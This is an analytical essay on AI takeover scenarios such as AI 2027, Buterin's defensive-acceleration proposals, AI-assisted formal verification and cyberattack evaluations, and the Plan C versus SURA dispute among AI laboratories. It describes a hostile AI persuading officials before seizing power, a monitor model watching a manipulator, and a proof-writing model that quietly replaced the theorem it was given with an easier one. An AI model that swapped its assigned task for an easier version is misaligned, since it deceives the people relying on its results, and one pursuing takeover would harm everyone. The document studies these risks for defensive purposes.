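Even excellent air filters would not protect a town against power cuts, the loss of its government or military defeat. Viliam expected an attacker to combine pathogens with poisoned water and drones, and to shoot the people who had bought filters. Demski added that a superintelligent AI would probably have a better plan than any people can think of, so defeating the plan in AI 2027 proves little.

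The risk from imperfect defences depends on whether an attacker can choose among several routes or must complete several steps. Suppose defences against disease, hacking and persuasion each have a 90% chance of holding, and their failures are independent. An attacker that needs to beat only one of them succeeds about 27% of the time, while one that must beat all three succeeds 0.1% of the time.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 has to win the trust of officials before it can get factories and weapons. According to the scenario, people could probably still have "pulled the plug" on an open coup in late 2027. A defence against persuasion could have stopped the takeover at that point. By 2030, Consensus-1 has an army of robots and can pick whichever attack is easiest. Buterin's layers of defence are therefore worth much more early on, although the attack he analyses comes at the end of the scenario.

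He could answer that defenders don't have to win outright, because a high chance of even partial failure would deter an already powerful AI from attacking. Like Shulman's version, this argument works only if failure would hurt the attacker. Kokotajlo accepted that the conflict might be "more like a messy war" than a clean strike, but he still expected people to lose it. France might protect its power grid from hackers, he wrote, but it would then have to defeat an army built by the combined industries of the United States and China. If Consensus-1 is confident of winning that war, a failed epidemic would do little more than delay it.

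Buterin preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting wolves and use it to attack. Kokotajlo also preferred armour where it was possible, but he argued that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all day. For superintelligence, he thought the best strategy was to ensure the most powerful AI systems at any given time are trustworthy.

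He challenged Buterin to write his own version, in which OpenBrain's AI wins the trust of its company and government and still can't take over. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the personal analysers, because nobody could build them until 2028, when Agent-5 might already be undermining whoever tried. Starting earlier with weaker analysers would avoid part of this problem. The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested needed only an ordinary commercial model and a prompt, though the manipulator it faced was only slightly more advanced than the warden.

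## Can software be made secure against AI attackers?

Consensus-1, the hostile AI in AI 2027, wouldn't need pathogens if it could remotely shut down every rival's power grid and robots. Buterin's reply to the scenario therefore depends on software that a superintelligent attacker can't break into. Omohundro had been arguing for provably correct software since 2007. Their proposals are most alike here, since both men would use AI to prove that the most important programs are correct.

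In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin says he thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity is "very defense-favoring", though he admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. He rejects the common view that true security is a lost cause and that people can only patch flaws quickly and deter attackers by stockpiling flaws to use against them. On that view, the worst case resembles the TV series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables almost the entire human fleet at once and spares only the ships without networks.

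### Finding the flaws first

Buterin expects trouble at first, because an attacker who is the only one with a superintelligent bug-finder will find plenty of flaws. But if equally good tools are openly available, developers can run them on every change to a program and fix the flaws before release. The security expert Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, argues that such tools help defenders even more than attackers, because once a defender patches a flaw, attackers can never use it.

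The next step is to reduce the amount of code that anyone has to trust. In *Vitalik*, an essay translated by the news site ChainCatcher, Buterin (2026) expects software to split into a secure core and less reliable parts around it. The outer parts run in sandboxes, which give each program only the permissions it needs, much like the capability-based systems that Peterson and colleagues wanted. If somebody hijacks a photo editor in a sandbox, the core still protects the owner's bank details. Buterin would keep the core small and use the extra programming capacity from AI to make it safer. His candidates for the core are Ethereum, at least part of the operating system's kernel, hardware for tasks that don't need much speed, and the systems behind internet-connected devices.

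The last step is to prove the core correct, so that its safety no longer depends on how well an attacker can find bugs.

Buterin's evidence that defenders are already gaining is thin. In 2025 he offered a chart of bugs per thousand lines of code, but an AI research tool had compiled it on the assumption that programmers use top-quality security techniques, which many don't. The number of bugs also stays the same if the rate halves while the amount of code doubles. His 2026 essay cites an argument by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that software contains a limited number of defects and that developers can now find them all. Mozilla has first-hand experience of the problem, but having a limited number of defects helps only if developers remove old ones faster than they add new ones.

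Buterin accepts that some bugs will remain, because people will often use the efficiency gains from AI to write more software instead of better software, and because human intentions are so complicated that a program can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing. He thinks neither problem applies to stopping an attacker from taking full control of "the thing keeping us alive". This is mostly convincing, though intentions can be complicated even there. For example, a hospital might want only a patient's own doctors to be able to change the settings on a ventilator, except in an emergency when the nearest doctor is a stranger.

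He adds that AI 2027 imagines a hundred million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. If they can't write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reason to think secure code is possible in such a world, but in the scenario the copies work for the attacker.

### Nine holes left

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that an attacker could use. The developer's tool finds 99% of them and the developer fixes those, which leaves ten. The attacker's tool finds 90% of the remaining ten, so the attacker has nine flaws to use. If any one of them is enough to take over a power station, the station is still unsafe.

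In general, if a program starts with F flaws, the developer finds a share d and the attacker finds a share a of the rest, the average number of usable holes is

F × (1 − d) × a.

| Case | Flaws at the start | Developer finds | Attacker finds, of the rest | Usable holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer uses no tool | 1,000 | 0% | 90% | 900 |
| Starting example | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| Ten times as much code | 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 90 |
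| Developer has a better tool | 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Attacker's tool finds nothing new | 1,000 | 99% | 0% | 0 |
| Only 1% of the code needs trust | 10 | 99% | 90% | 0.09 |

Once a developer has fixed the bugs their own tool found, an attacker whose tool can find only those same bugs has nothing to exploit. This is why Buterin wants the best bug-finding tools to be available to everyone. But AI models don't search the same way each time, so an attacker who ran the same model for longer would probably find something new.

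Isolation helps a lot. When only 1% of the code has to be trusted, there is about a 9% chance that this trusted core contains an exploitable flaw. One company might accept that risk, but a society depends on many such cores. If 20 of them each have this risk and their flaws are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one is open to attack.

Bug-finding alone would have to be extraordinarily good to make all 20 cores safe. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, but it takes a lot of work per line of code, so it makes sense to begin with a small core. Omohundro's scaffolding strategy also started small.

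### What a proof covers

Buterin illustrates proof with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Every third number is even. A short argument proves that this always holds, which checking the first million numbers would not. After an odd number and an even number, the next three are odd (odd + even), odd (even + odd) and even (odd + odd). The last two are again odd and even, so the pattern repeats forever.

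A program is a mathematical object, so a proof about it can cover every input it could receive. Testing covers far fewer, since even a four-byte input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and 100 million tests would cover less than 3% of them. Software such as Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, can check the steps of such a proof.

*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes one such program, lean-zip, which compresses files. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, built it with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months and some 660 sessions. The main theorem is that compressing any file smaller than about a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

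Another programmer then set an AI agent to attack lean-zip. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, he first removed the theorems so that the proofs wouldn't lead the agent to stop searching early. After more than 105 million tests, the agent had found no memory errors in the proved code, and it rated the program among the most memory-safe it had analysed. But it found two flaws in code that nobody had proved anything about: one in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs, and one in a part of lean-zip that reads archive files.

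This is good evidence that proofs work where people apply them, and that attackers will look for flaws elsewhere. The flaw in the runtime is more worrying because every Lean program depends on the runtime. Buterin and Omohundro would both say that the runtime needs a proof too.

A proof also shows only that a program matches its specification, which may be incomplete or wrong. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's main theorem without compressing anything. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) gives a more serious example from a cryptographic library made by Cryspen. The specification used the same rounding constant, 1664, in two formulas, although it was right for only one. In the other, at one common setting, a stored zero should expand to zero but instead becomes 1664 ÷ 16 = 104, so a program that matched the specification would be wrong. Symbolic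 Software is in a dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

Buterin lists other failures in his essay. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that another Cryspen library produced different signatures on different computers from the same input. The error was in processor-specific code that the developers had not finished proving correct. In 2011 researchers found a bug in a verified compiler, caused by a mathematical model of the processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption method with a proof that reading a message was as hard as factoring a large number. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick the owner into decrypting chosen messages could use that same property to break the method completely.

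Even if a program is flawless, the computer running it can leak information. Someone a few metres away can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring tiny changes in the computer's electrical signals. Engineers have tried to prove that devices resist such attacks, but the proofs rely on a mathematical model of what an attacker can measure, and a real attacker may measure something else. Buterin wants manufacturers to design chips and factories around verification. He mentions IRIS, a project that makes hardware easier to verify, as a possible starting point.

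Nor does a proof cover people. An employee who gives a stranger her password has defeated a perfectly correct login program.

Buterin concludes that no proof can show that a program does what people want, because nobody can write down human intentions completely. He recommends stating the intention in several different ways and checking that they agree. A developer might have AI write a very fast version of a program and a slow version that people can read, then prove that both always give the same answer. Ten colleagues might each list properties that the program should have. Even with these checks, Ethereum could end up with ten provably equivalent versions of its central program that share the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

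Somebody still has to read the final theorem, because the proof checker can't detect whether an AI has changed the statement it was asked to prove. Leanstral, an AI model that Buterin uses to write proofs on his laptop, once replaced the statement he had given it with an easier one.

### Proofs about AI systems

Omohundro wanted proofs about AI systems as well as the software they might attack. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) calls the world's technology "woefully buggy, insecure, and sloppy". He grants that an AI that had learned human morality by trial and error might be safe, but doesn't see how people could be sure enough of that to use it responsibly without a rigorous argument, meaning a proof.

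In 2023 he and the physicist Max Tegmark developed this idea in *Provably safe systems*. They expected AI to make proofs much easier to find. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a simple program could check the proof. They also wanted hardware that enforces such proofs, so that a powerful system could run only in ways people had approved.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Omohundro wrote with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, divides the task among three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

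For a machine that makes DNA, the specification might be that it never produces anything that could start an epidemic. The world model would then have to predict what any DNA sequence does in a human body, which is far harder than comparing the sequence with a list.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (LessWrong, 2024) that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI involve bodies and societies too complicated to model accurately. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions in enormous detail. A proof about a device also stops being useful if somebody alters the device, so it would need repeated inspection. He doubted that AI would solve these problems before it became dangerous.

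Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to prove things about every possible system, since they can choose designs that are easy to reason about. They also don't need a perfect model. Bridge engineers, for example, use simplified equations and leave a safety margin for whatever the equations omit.

Dickson seems right about open-ended claims, such as that an AI adviser will never harm anyone. Omohundro's answer works better for things that people design from scratch, and those matter most for hardening. To prove that a water pump's controller rejects commands without a valid signature, nobody has to model the human body. Hardening therefore needs much less from verification than guaranteed-safe AI does, and it could succeed even if Dickson is right about the rest. (Buterin's 2026 essay credits Ethereum developers and cryptographers, and doesn't mention Omohundro.)

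### 180 million lines of proof

Formal verification was rare for decades because writing the proofs took experts a long time. Companies used it where mistakes were especially expensive. Omohundro notes that Intel began verifying its chips after an arithmetic error in the Pentium processor cost it $475 million. Developers have since formally verified parts of the cryptography in web browsers, according to Buterin.

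In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would make verification vastly cheaper and bring it into ordinary programming. AI models make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects invalid steps, so a model can keep trying for hours without supervision. Kleppmann hoped that programmers would eventually describe the properties they want and never need to look at the code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) suggests he was right about the cost. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are free code that other programs build on. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

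OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how the researchers automatically turned each existing test into a specification. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. A typical compiled program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. A proof checker can read proofs that are too long for any person to read.

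While trying to prove the code safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. A failed proof can be useful because it often leads to the flaw. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of a widely used compression program follows its published standard, which is a stronger result than showing that it never crashes.

Most of the proofs rule out memory errors and similar failures, which attackers often use to take control of a program, but not mistakes in what the program is supposed to do. A hospital's records system could be free of memory errors and still show one patient's file to another. The proofs cover only the code that the original tests would reach, and only in versions compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. Somebody would need to repeat the work for more common processors.

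Even so, this is close to what Omohundro hoped for in 2007, when he proposed software that writes provably correct code. People had written the libraries as ordinary software, without planning to prove anything about them. Peterson and colleagues had expected society to replace its insecure software very slowly, but if AI can repair existing code and prove it correct, society may have to replace less of it.

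### A network that nobody was watching

Attackers have been improving too. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

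The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger protection than the one in April, and its designers had not planted a way in. The models found routes the designers didn't know about, like the nine holes in the example above. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. If the true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of succeeding in all 12 independent runs would be less than 5%.

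The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was watching. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours and disconnect the machines the intruder had reached, though the attack on Hugging Face in July lasted a weekend. Repeating the test with defenders would be useful, especially if they also had an AI model.

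The result is also consistent with Buterin's long-run claim, because the designers had protected the network with strong but conventional methods, and he expects conventional software to suffer in the short term. But the test does show that an attack on such a network can now be very cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

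Low prices help defenders too, if they can use the same models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a company could attack its own network every week for a year for less than $9,000. The company would still have to fix whatever the model found, which usually costs far more. It would also need a version of the model that will help. Hugging Face's investigators couldn't get commercial models to help them, even though Hugging Face was the victim.

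### Patching in a hurry

After a developer finds and fixes a flaw, the fix must reach every product that contains the faulty code, and then every customer who uses those products. If half the remaining customers install a patch each month, one in eight is still exposed after three months. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. Schneier's point that a patch permanently denies a flaw to attackers is true only for people who install it.

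AI also changes how long it makes sense to test a patch before installing it. Many organisations test patches first because a bad one can shut down their systems. Suppose a week of testing would cut a hospital's chance of an outage from 5% to 1%. If an outage costs $2 million, testing saves $80,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $10 million and attackers have a 0.5% chance of getting in during that week, waiting costs $50,000 on average, so the hospital should test. If AI raises the chance of a break-in to 2%, waiting costs $200,000, and the hospital should install the patch at once despite the higher risk of an outage.

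The US director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the National Security Agency to work on patching flaws that AI had found. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, reported that failures that month also affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

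Patching can interrupt a defender's service even when no one is attacking. This risk should fall as old flaws run out and defenders can prove that a fix doesn't break anything else, but it is highest when AI first finds thousands of flaws at once. Hospitals and small towns will find it hardest to keep up, since they run old equipment and have few people to patch it.

Buterin's long-run claim could be correct and still come too late. If proved software is common by 2035 and a dangerous AI system arrives in 2030, that system will face whatever people had managed to install by then. The remedy is probably to prove and replace the most dangerous targets first, but somebody has to decide what they are and pay for the work. (Buterin's liability rule would give their owners a reason to start.)

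### When the mathematics weakens

Buterin defended his view publicly in September 2026, after the commentator Liron Shapira predicted, with 50% confidence, that the price of Bitcoin would fall by at least half within two years because AI would undermine its supposed security. Crowdfund Insider (2026) reports that Buterin took the opposite side. He was still optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and thought the main problem was getting through the transition. He expected Bitcoin to cope well with problems that its users could fix without agreeing on new rules, for example by updating their software. He saw only a "tiny" chance of a break in its hash functions (the mathematical functions that fix its records in place) or its proof-of-work system (the computing contest that decides who adds to them). He said he had in effect already made the bet, because about 90% of his wealth was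 in cryptocurrency.

His money shows that he is sincere, though he made his fortune from Ethereum long before this argument. The claim about hash functions covers only one kind of cryptography.

On 8 October Buterin also warned that mathematical research with AI could reveal weaknesses in lattice-based cryptography, as Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. The security of this cryptography depends on problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which mathematicians believe are very hard to solve. Engineers have been adopting it because quantum computers could break some older methods, so users who hurry to protect themselves from quantum computers might become more exposed to attacks found with AI. Buterin advised developers to prepare for weaknesses in both old and new methods, and told owners of cryptocurrency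 not to rush their money into new wallets.

Software that has been proved secure also faces this danger. Buterin's essay describes a theorem about the encrypted messaging app Signal. It shows that anyone who could learn a message's key just by listening in could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers think is hard. If an AI found a fast way to solve that problem, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer guarantee that the key is secret.

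According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, Buterin later said that AI was unlikely to break existing cryptographic methods completely. He pointed to recent AI-assisted progress in multiplying integers and matrices, which had coincided with new attacks on lattice-based systems. He added that an algorithm can need fewer steps in theory and still be too cumbersome to use. If a system turns out to be too weak, developers can lengthen its keys, which makes it slower.

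Whether longer keys are enough depends on how quickly the number of steps in an attack grows with the length of the key. Suppose the best attack on an n-bit key takes 2ⁿ steps, so a 128-bit key requires 2¹²⁸. If an AI finds an attack that takes only 2^(0.8n) steps, a 160-bit key restores the original protection, which is inconvenient but manageable. If the new attack takes n⁵ steps, the same protection would require a key of about 50 million bits, and developers would have to abandon the method. Buterin expects the kind of problem that longer keys can fix. He thinks even a severe event would be a one-time disruption, after which people would use stronger settings.

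Nobody can be certain that these cryptographic methods are secure, because the main evidence is that clever people have failed to break them. AI models are now searching for weaknesses where people didn't look. Investors may have become less confident too. Bitcoin traded near $80,000 when Buterin answered Shapira, and EconoTimes reported a low of $40,806 over the first weekend of December, a drop of 49%. But a falling price doesn't show that anyone has broken the cryptography, and the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that no practical attack had emerged.

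For encrypted data, the disruption might last much longer than Buterin suggests. A longer key protects only what people encrypt after they adopt it. If somebody copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2025 and the old method fails in 2028, the thief will be able to read them, even if the hospital has since patched its systems.

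## One trusted leader or many defenders: the dispute over Plan C

By 3 December 2026, three US government bodies and eight large technology companies had urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) warned that AI would keep gaining unexpected abilities, and that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. On this view, people are safer when a careful company is far enough ahead to find each danger first.

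In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defended what he calls Plan C, which is built on such a lead. Four weeks later, Buterin explained in an essay why he considers Plan C the exact opposite of the moral ideas he learned from Alexander, whom he has looked up to since his teens. He claims only medium confidence in the essay's argument.

### A plan for when the pause fails

Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause on AI development that would ideally last decades. (The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, published its own Plan A in July, and Alexander introduced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).) Plan C is for a world in which nobody can get that pause and the race goes on. It has four steps:

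1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is on the brink of superintelligence, these careful companies agree to pause together.
3. They "burn the lead", which means spending the pause on alignment research.
4. They release a superintelligent AI that they hope is aligned, just before a careless rival would release its own.

The length of the lead sets the time available for the third step, so a single careful company with a six-month lead would have six months, and two companies with a joint lead of two months would have two. The trusted leader in Plan C can therefore be a small group. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a plan in which the leaders also push for a worldwide halt and later share the gains. In Alexander's version, the worldwide pause belongs to Plan A, and Plan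 C begins after Plan A has failed.

The case for Plan C is that careful companies can't end the race by leaving it. If they all closed, their rivals would keep training models, and the most powerful AI would belong to someone less careful. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, for this reason. Waiting until the last moment would also let researchers study alignment with the help of AI systems almost as capable as the ones they fear.

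A lead also makes it easier for a company to be cautious. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more closely during training and delaying when something looks risky. Both are expensive, and a company with rivals close behind may skip them. (The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.) CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls Anthropic's version of the plan deeply flawed but accepts some of the case for staying ahead, granting that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

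### What a company gives up by stopping

Alexander uses "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", to mean the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should resign, and that a careful country should restrict AI even if others race on. He thinks this gives up Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A.

Whether he is right depends on how much better a careful leader would do than a careless one. Suppose the world has a 90% chance of a good outcome after a global pause, 50% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does. Suppose also that a pause has a 10% chance of happening if the careful company keeps going. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. If the company stops, and this raises the chance of a pause to q, the overall chance is

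90% × q + 20% × (1 − q),

which exceeds 54% only when q is above 49%. The table repeats the calculation with other invented values.

| Case | Good outcome with a careful leader | Good outcome if the company stops and no global pause follows | Chance of a pause that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | 20% | 49% |
| Careful leader is only slightly better | 25% | 20% | 16% |
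| Company resumes if nobody follows | 50% | 40% | 28% |

The second case is close to the view of people who think nobody could align a superintelligent AI in the last few months of a race. They see a careful leader as barely an improvement, so they think even a small chance of inspiring a pause justifies stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, isn't fully convinced that alignment would be hopeless under those conditions. He agrees that many good futures may come through Plan C, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure.

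The third case resembles a proposal by Irving (2026) in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody joined it. It would lose only part of its lead. This seems better than either extreme if the company uses the pause to persuade others. Irving warns that a promise to pause this way may not be easier to get from a company than a simple stop, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following.

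### If every laboratory followed the same plan

Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) starts from a 2010s essay in which Alexander distinguishes weapons that favour people who are right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anybody, such as violence. Buterin also draws a rule from Alexander's writing of that period: treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because anyone can believe that they are the good side and must get there first. For example, a Chinese laboratory that distrusted American companies could follow Alexander's four steps exactly.

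Several laboratories might each try to be the trusted leader. According to EconoTimes, Buterin predicts that they would treat a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, become more secretive, and define the trusted group more and more narrowly. There is already some evidence of the attitude he fears. When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, Fortune (2026) described a theory that the race to be first is justified because no rival would act as responsibly. Two current employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said.

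Mistrust would reduce the time available for alignment. For example, two careful companies might be seven and six months ahead of the nearest careless rival. If they trust each other, both can pause for about six months. Otherwise, the leader can pause for only one month before the other overtakes it. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

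Plan C also depends on the leader aligning and controlling a very powerful system, which nobody has done. According to EconoTimes, Buterin lists three uncertain assumptions: that people can align such a system at all, that its abilities can be separated from its safety, and that the leader can keep control of it under the pressure of a race. Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous, so he and Buterin disagree less about the risk than about whether a better option exists.

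If a single leader gets alignment wrong, nobody else has a comparable system to correct the mistake. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of unknowingly building an AI that turns against people. With one leader, the risk is 10%. With three equal developers whose failures are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one AI goes wrong, but only about a 3% chance that two or more do. Three developers are therefore safer if two sound AI systems can contain a bad one, and more dangerous if a single bad one is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all three used the same flawed method and failed together, having three would not help.

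Buterin's argument for many developers thus depends on his claim that people can harden society. He thinks defence is hopeless mainly when one actor is far ahead of everyone else, and Plan C would deliberately put one actor far ahead. In July 2025 he had advised people to "armor the sheep" rather than only hunt the wolves. Plan C would instead rely on one powerful protector, leaving everyone else defenceless if it turned on them. Alexander could answer that the race might produce a dominant and dangerous actor anyway, and that such a protector would then be the only hope. His answer is a good one if the leader will pull away whatever anyone does, but Buterin's seems better if other developers can stay within a few months of the leader.

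The last objection is about who benefits. Buterin says the major laboratories' plans to share wealth focus on their own countries' populations and include no enforceable arrangement for the rest of the world. A farmer in Kenya would share the risk if an alignment project failed but would have no legal claim on the profits if it succeeded. A treaty could give her that claim, so this fault in the current plans could be fixed without giving up the idea of a leader.

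### Ukraine and the second militia

Alexander replied to Buterin with analogies in which somebody who prefers a mutual agreement keeps fighting for the better side when the agreement fails. He hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to disarm, but he doesn't think one country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, offers other analogies. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety begins building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

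The doomsday device corrects a flaw in the comparison with Ukraine, because a misaligned superintelligence endangers everybody, including the company that built it, while a Ukrainian shell endangers mainly the people it is fired at. But the Mexican analogy includes a government that can arrest both militias. Plan C is for a world in which no such authority has stopped the race, so the analogy is an argument for Plan A, which Alexander also prefers.

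### A model in three countries

Buterin's alternatives aim to prevent any one organisation from gaining a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists public access to models, defences spread among many parties, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He recommends SURA as one option for an employee who thinks a leading laboratory's work is too dangerous. The employee could also move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leave quietly.

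One of his suggestions is a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights (its trained parameters) between jurisdictions. Most AI models process information through a sequence of layers, so the first 30 layers of a 90-layer model could be in Switzerland, the next 30 in India and the last 30 in Brazil. No government could then run or copy the whole model by raiding the data centre in its territory, and any of the three could stop the model from running by refusing to take part.

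Such a model would run slowly. If each word took a fifth of a second to pass through all three countries, a 1,000-word answer would take more than three minutes. This would annoy customers but wouldn't matter much to researchers studying a dangerous model. A harder problem is that the developer might keep a complete copy from the training stage. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that the three parts match the model that inspectors tested, but not that no complete copy exists elsewhere. To rule this out, inspectors would have to be present during training, or the developer would have to split the model from the beginning.

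Splitting a model's weights would also be pointless if anybody could download them, so a model can't be both split and open-weight. The most sensible combination is probably to split the few models that could do catastrophic harm and publish weaker ones. Somebody would still have to decide which models belong in each group. A body that decided this for the whole world would have considerable power, as would the bodies in Buterin's scheme for pausing AI hardware.

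### How long defenders have

Open-weight models help defenders whom a closed company refuses or ignores, as they helped Hugging Face's investigators in July. They also limit what a closed company can demand, because its customers can go elsewhere. This matters to Buterin, who has sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and other countries. He has a hard time taking seriously the label "distillation attackers" for them. (Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.)

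Attackers can download the same models and remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once it is public. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that GLM 5.3, a later version of the model that Hugging Face's investigators used, was able to compromise the Firefox browser. The defenders' main advantage is therefore that they can use the best closed models before attackers get an equally good open model.

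Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap at six to seven months in October. Suppose developers need f months to find and fix a flaw after a new closed model appears, and half of the remaining users install the fix every h months. If open-weight models catch up after g months, the share of users still exposed at that point is

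(½)^((g − f) ÷ h).

| Gap in months (g) | Months to find and fix (f) | Months for half to install (h) | Users still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 6.5 | 2 | 1 | 4% |
| 6.5 | 2 | 3 | 35% |
| 9.5 | 2 | 3 | 18% |

The gap that Epoch AI measured is probably long enough for a web browser that updates itself, but it may leave a third of the machines exposed in the case of hospital equipment that engineers must update by hand. The last row adds three months to the gap, as if defenders had received the model three months before the public. That would halve the number of exposed hospitals but still leave nearly one in five exposed.

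The calculation favors defenders in some ways. Criminals can also misuse closed models by getting around their safeguards, so they don't always have to wait for an open one. Each new generation of models may find flaws that the last one missed, and defenders would then need more time to fix them. The figures also apply only to software. A longer gap does little to protect people from a new virus if nobody uses the time to make a vaccine or clean the air. The case for publishing a model's weights is much stronger if the model is good at finding bugs than if it is good at designing pathogens.

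The proposals also conflict over how wide the gap should be. A hospital that needs time to patch would like open-weight models to be further behind, while someone who fears that one company will dominate the world would like them to be closer. Alexander's careful companies also need a wide gap if they count the open-weight laboratories among their careless rivals, because a three-month gap gives them only about three months of lead to use up. (The leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, so their true lead may be longer.) Buterin can't have both the longest possible time to patch and the smallest possible advantage for closed laboratories, but he could support delaying the release of a model's weights until the most important software has been patched.

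### Defence by invitation

AI companies have adopted parts of defensive acceleration while keeping control of the technology. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, after finding that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. Such programmes give a powerful model to chosen defenders first, so that they can repair their software before attackers have anything similar. OpenAI calls some of its biology work "defensive acceleration".

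Early access makes good use of a lead, and the table suggests it can protect many people. But the company chooses who counts as a defender. A bank it already works with will probably be easier to approve than a small hospital abroad, and a Chinese browser maker may not qualify. The company can also end the programme whenever it likes.

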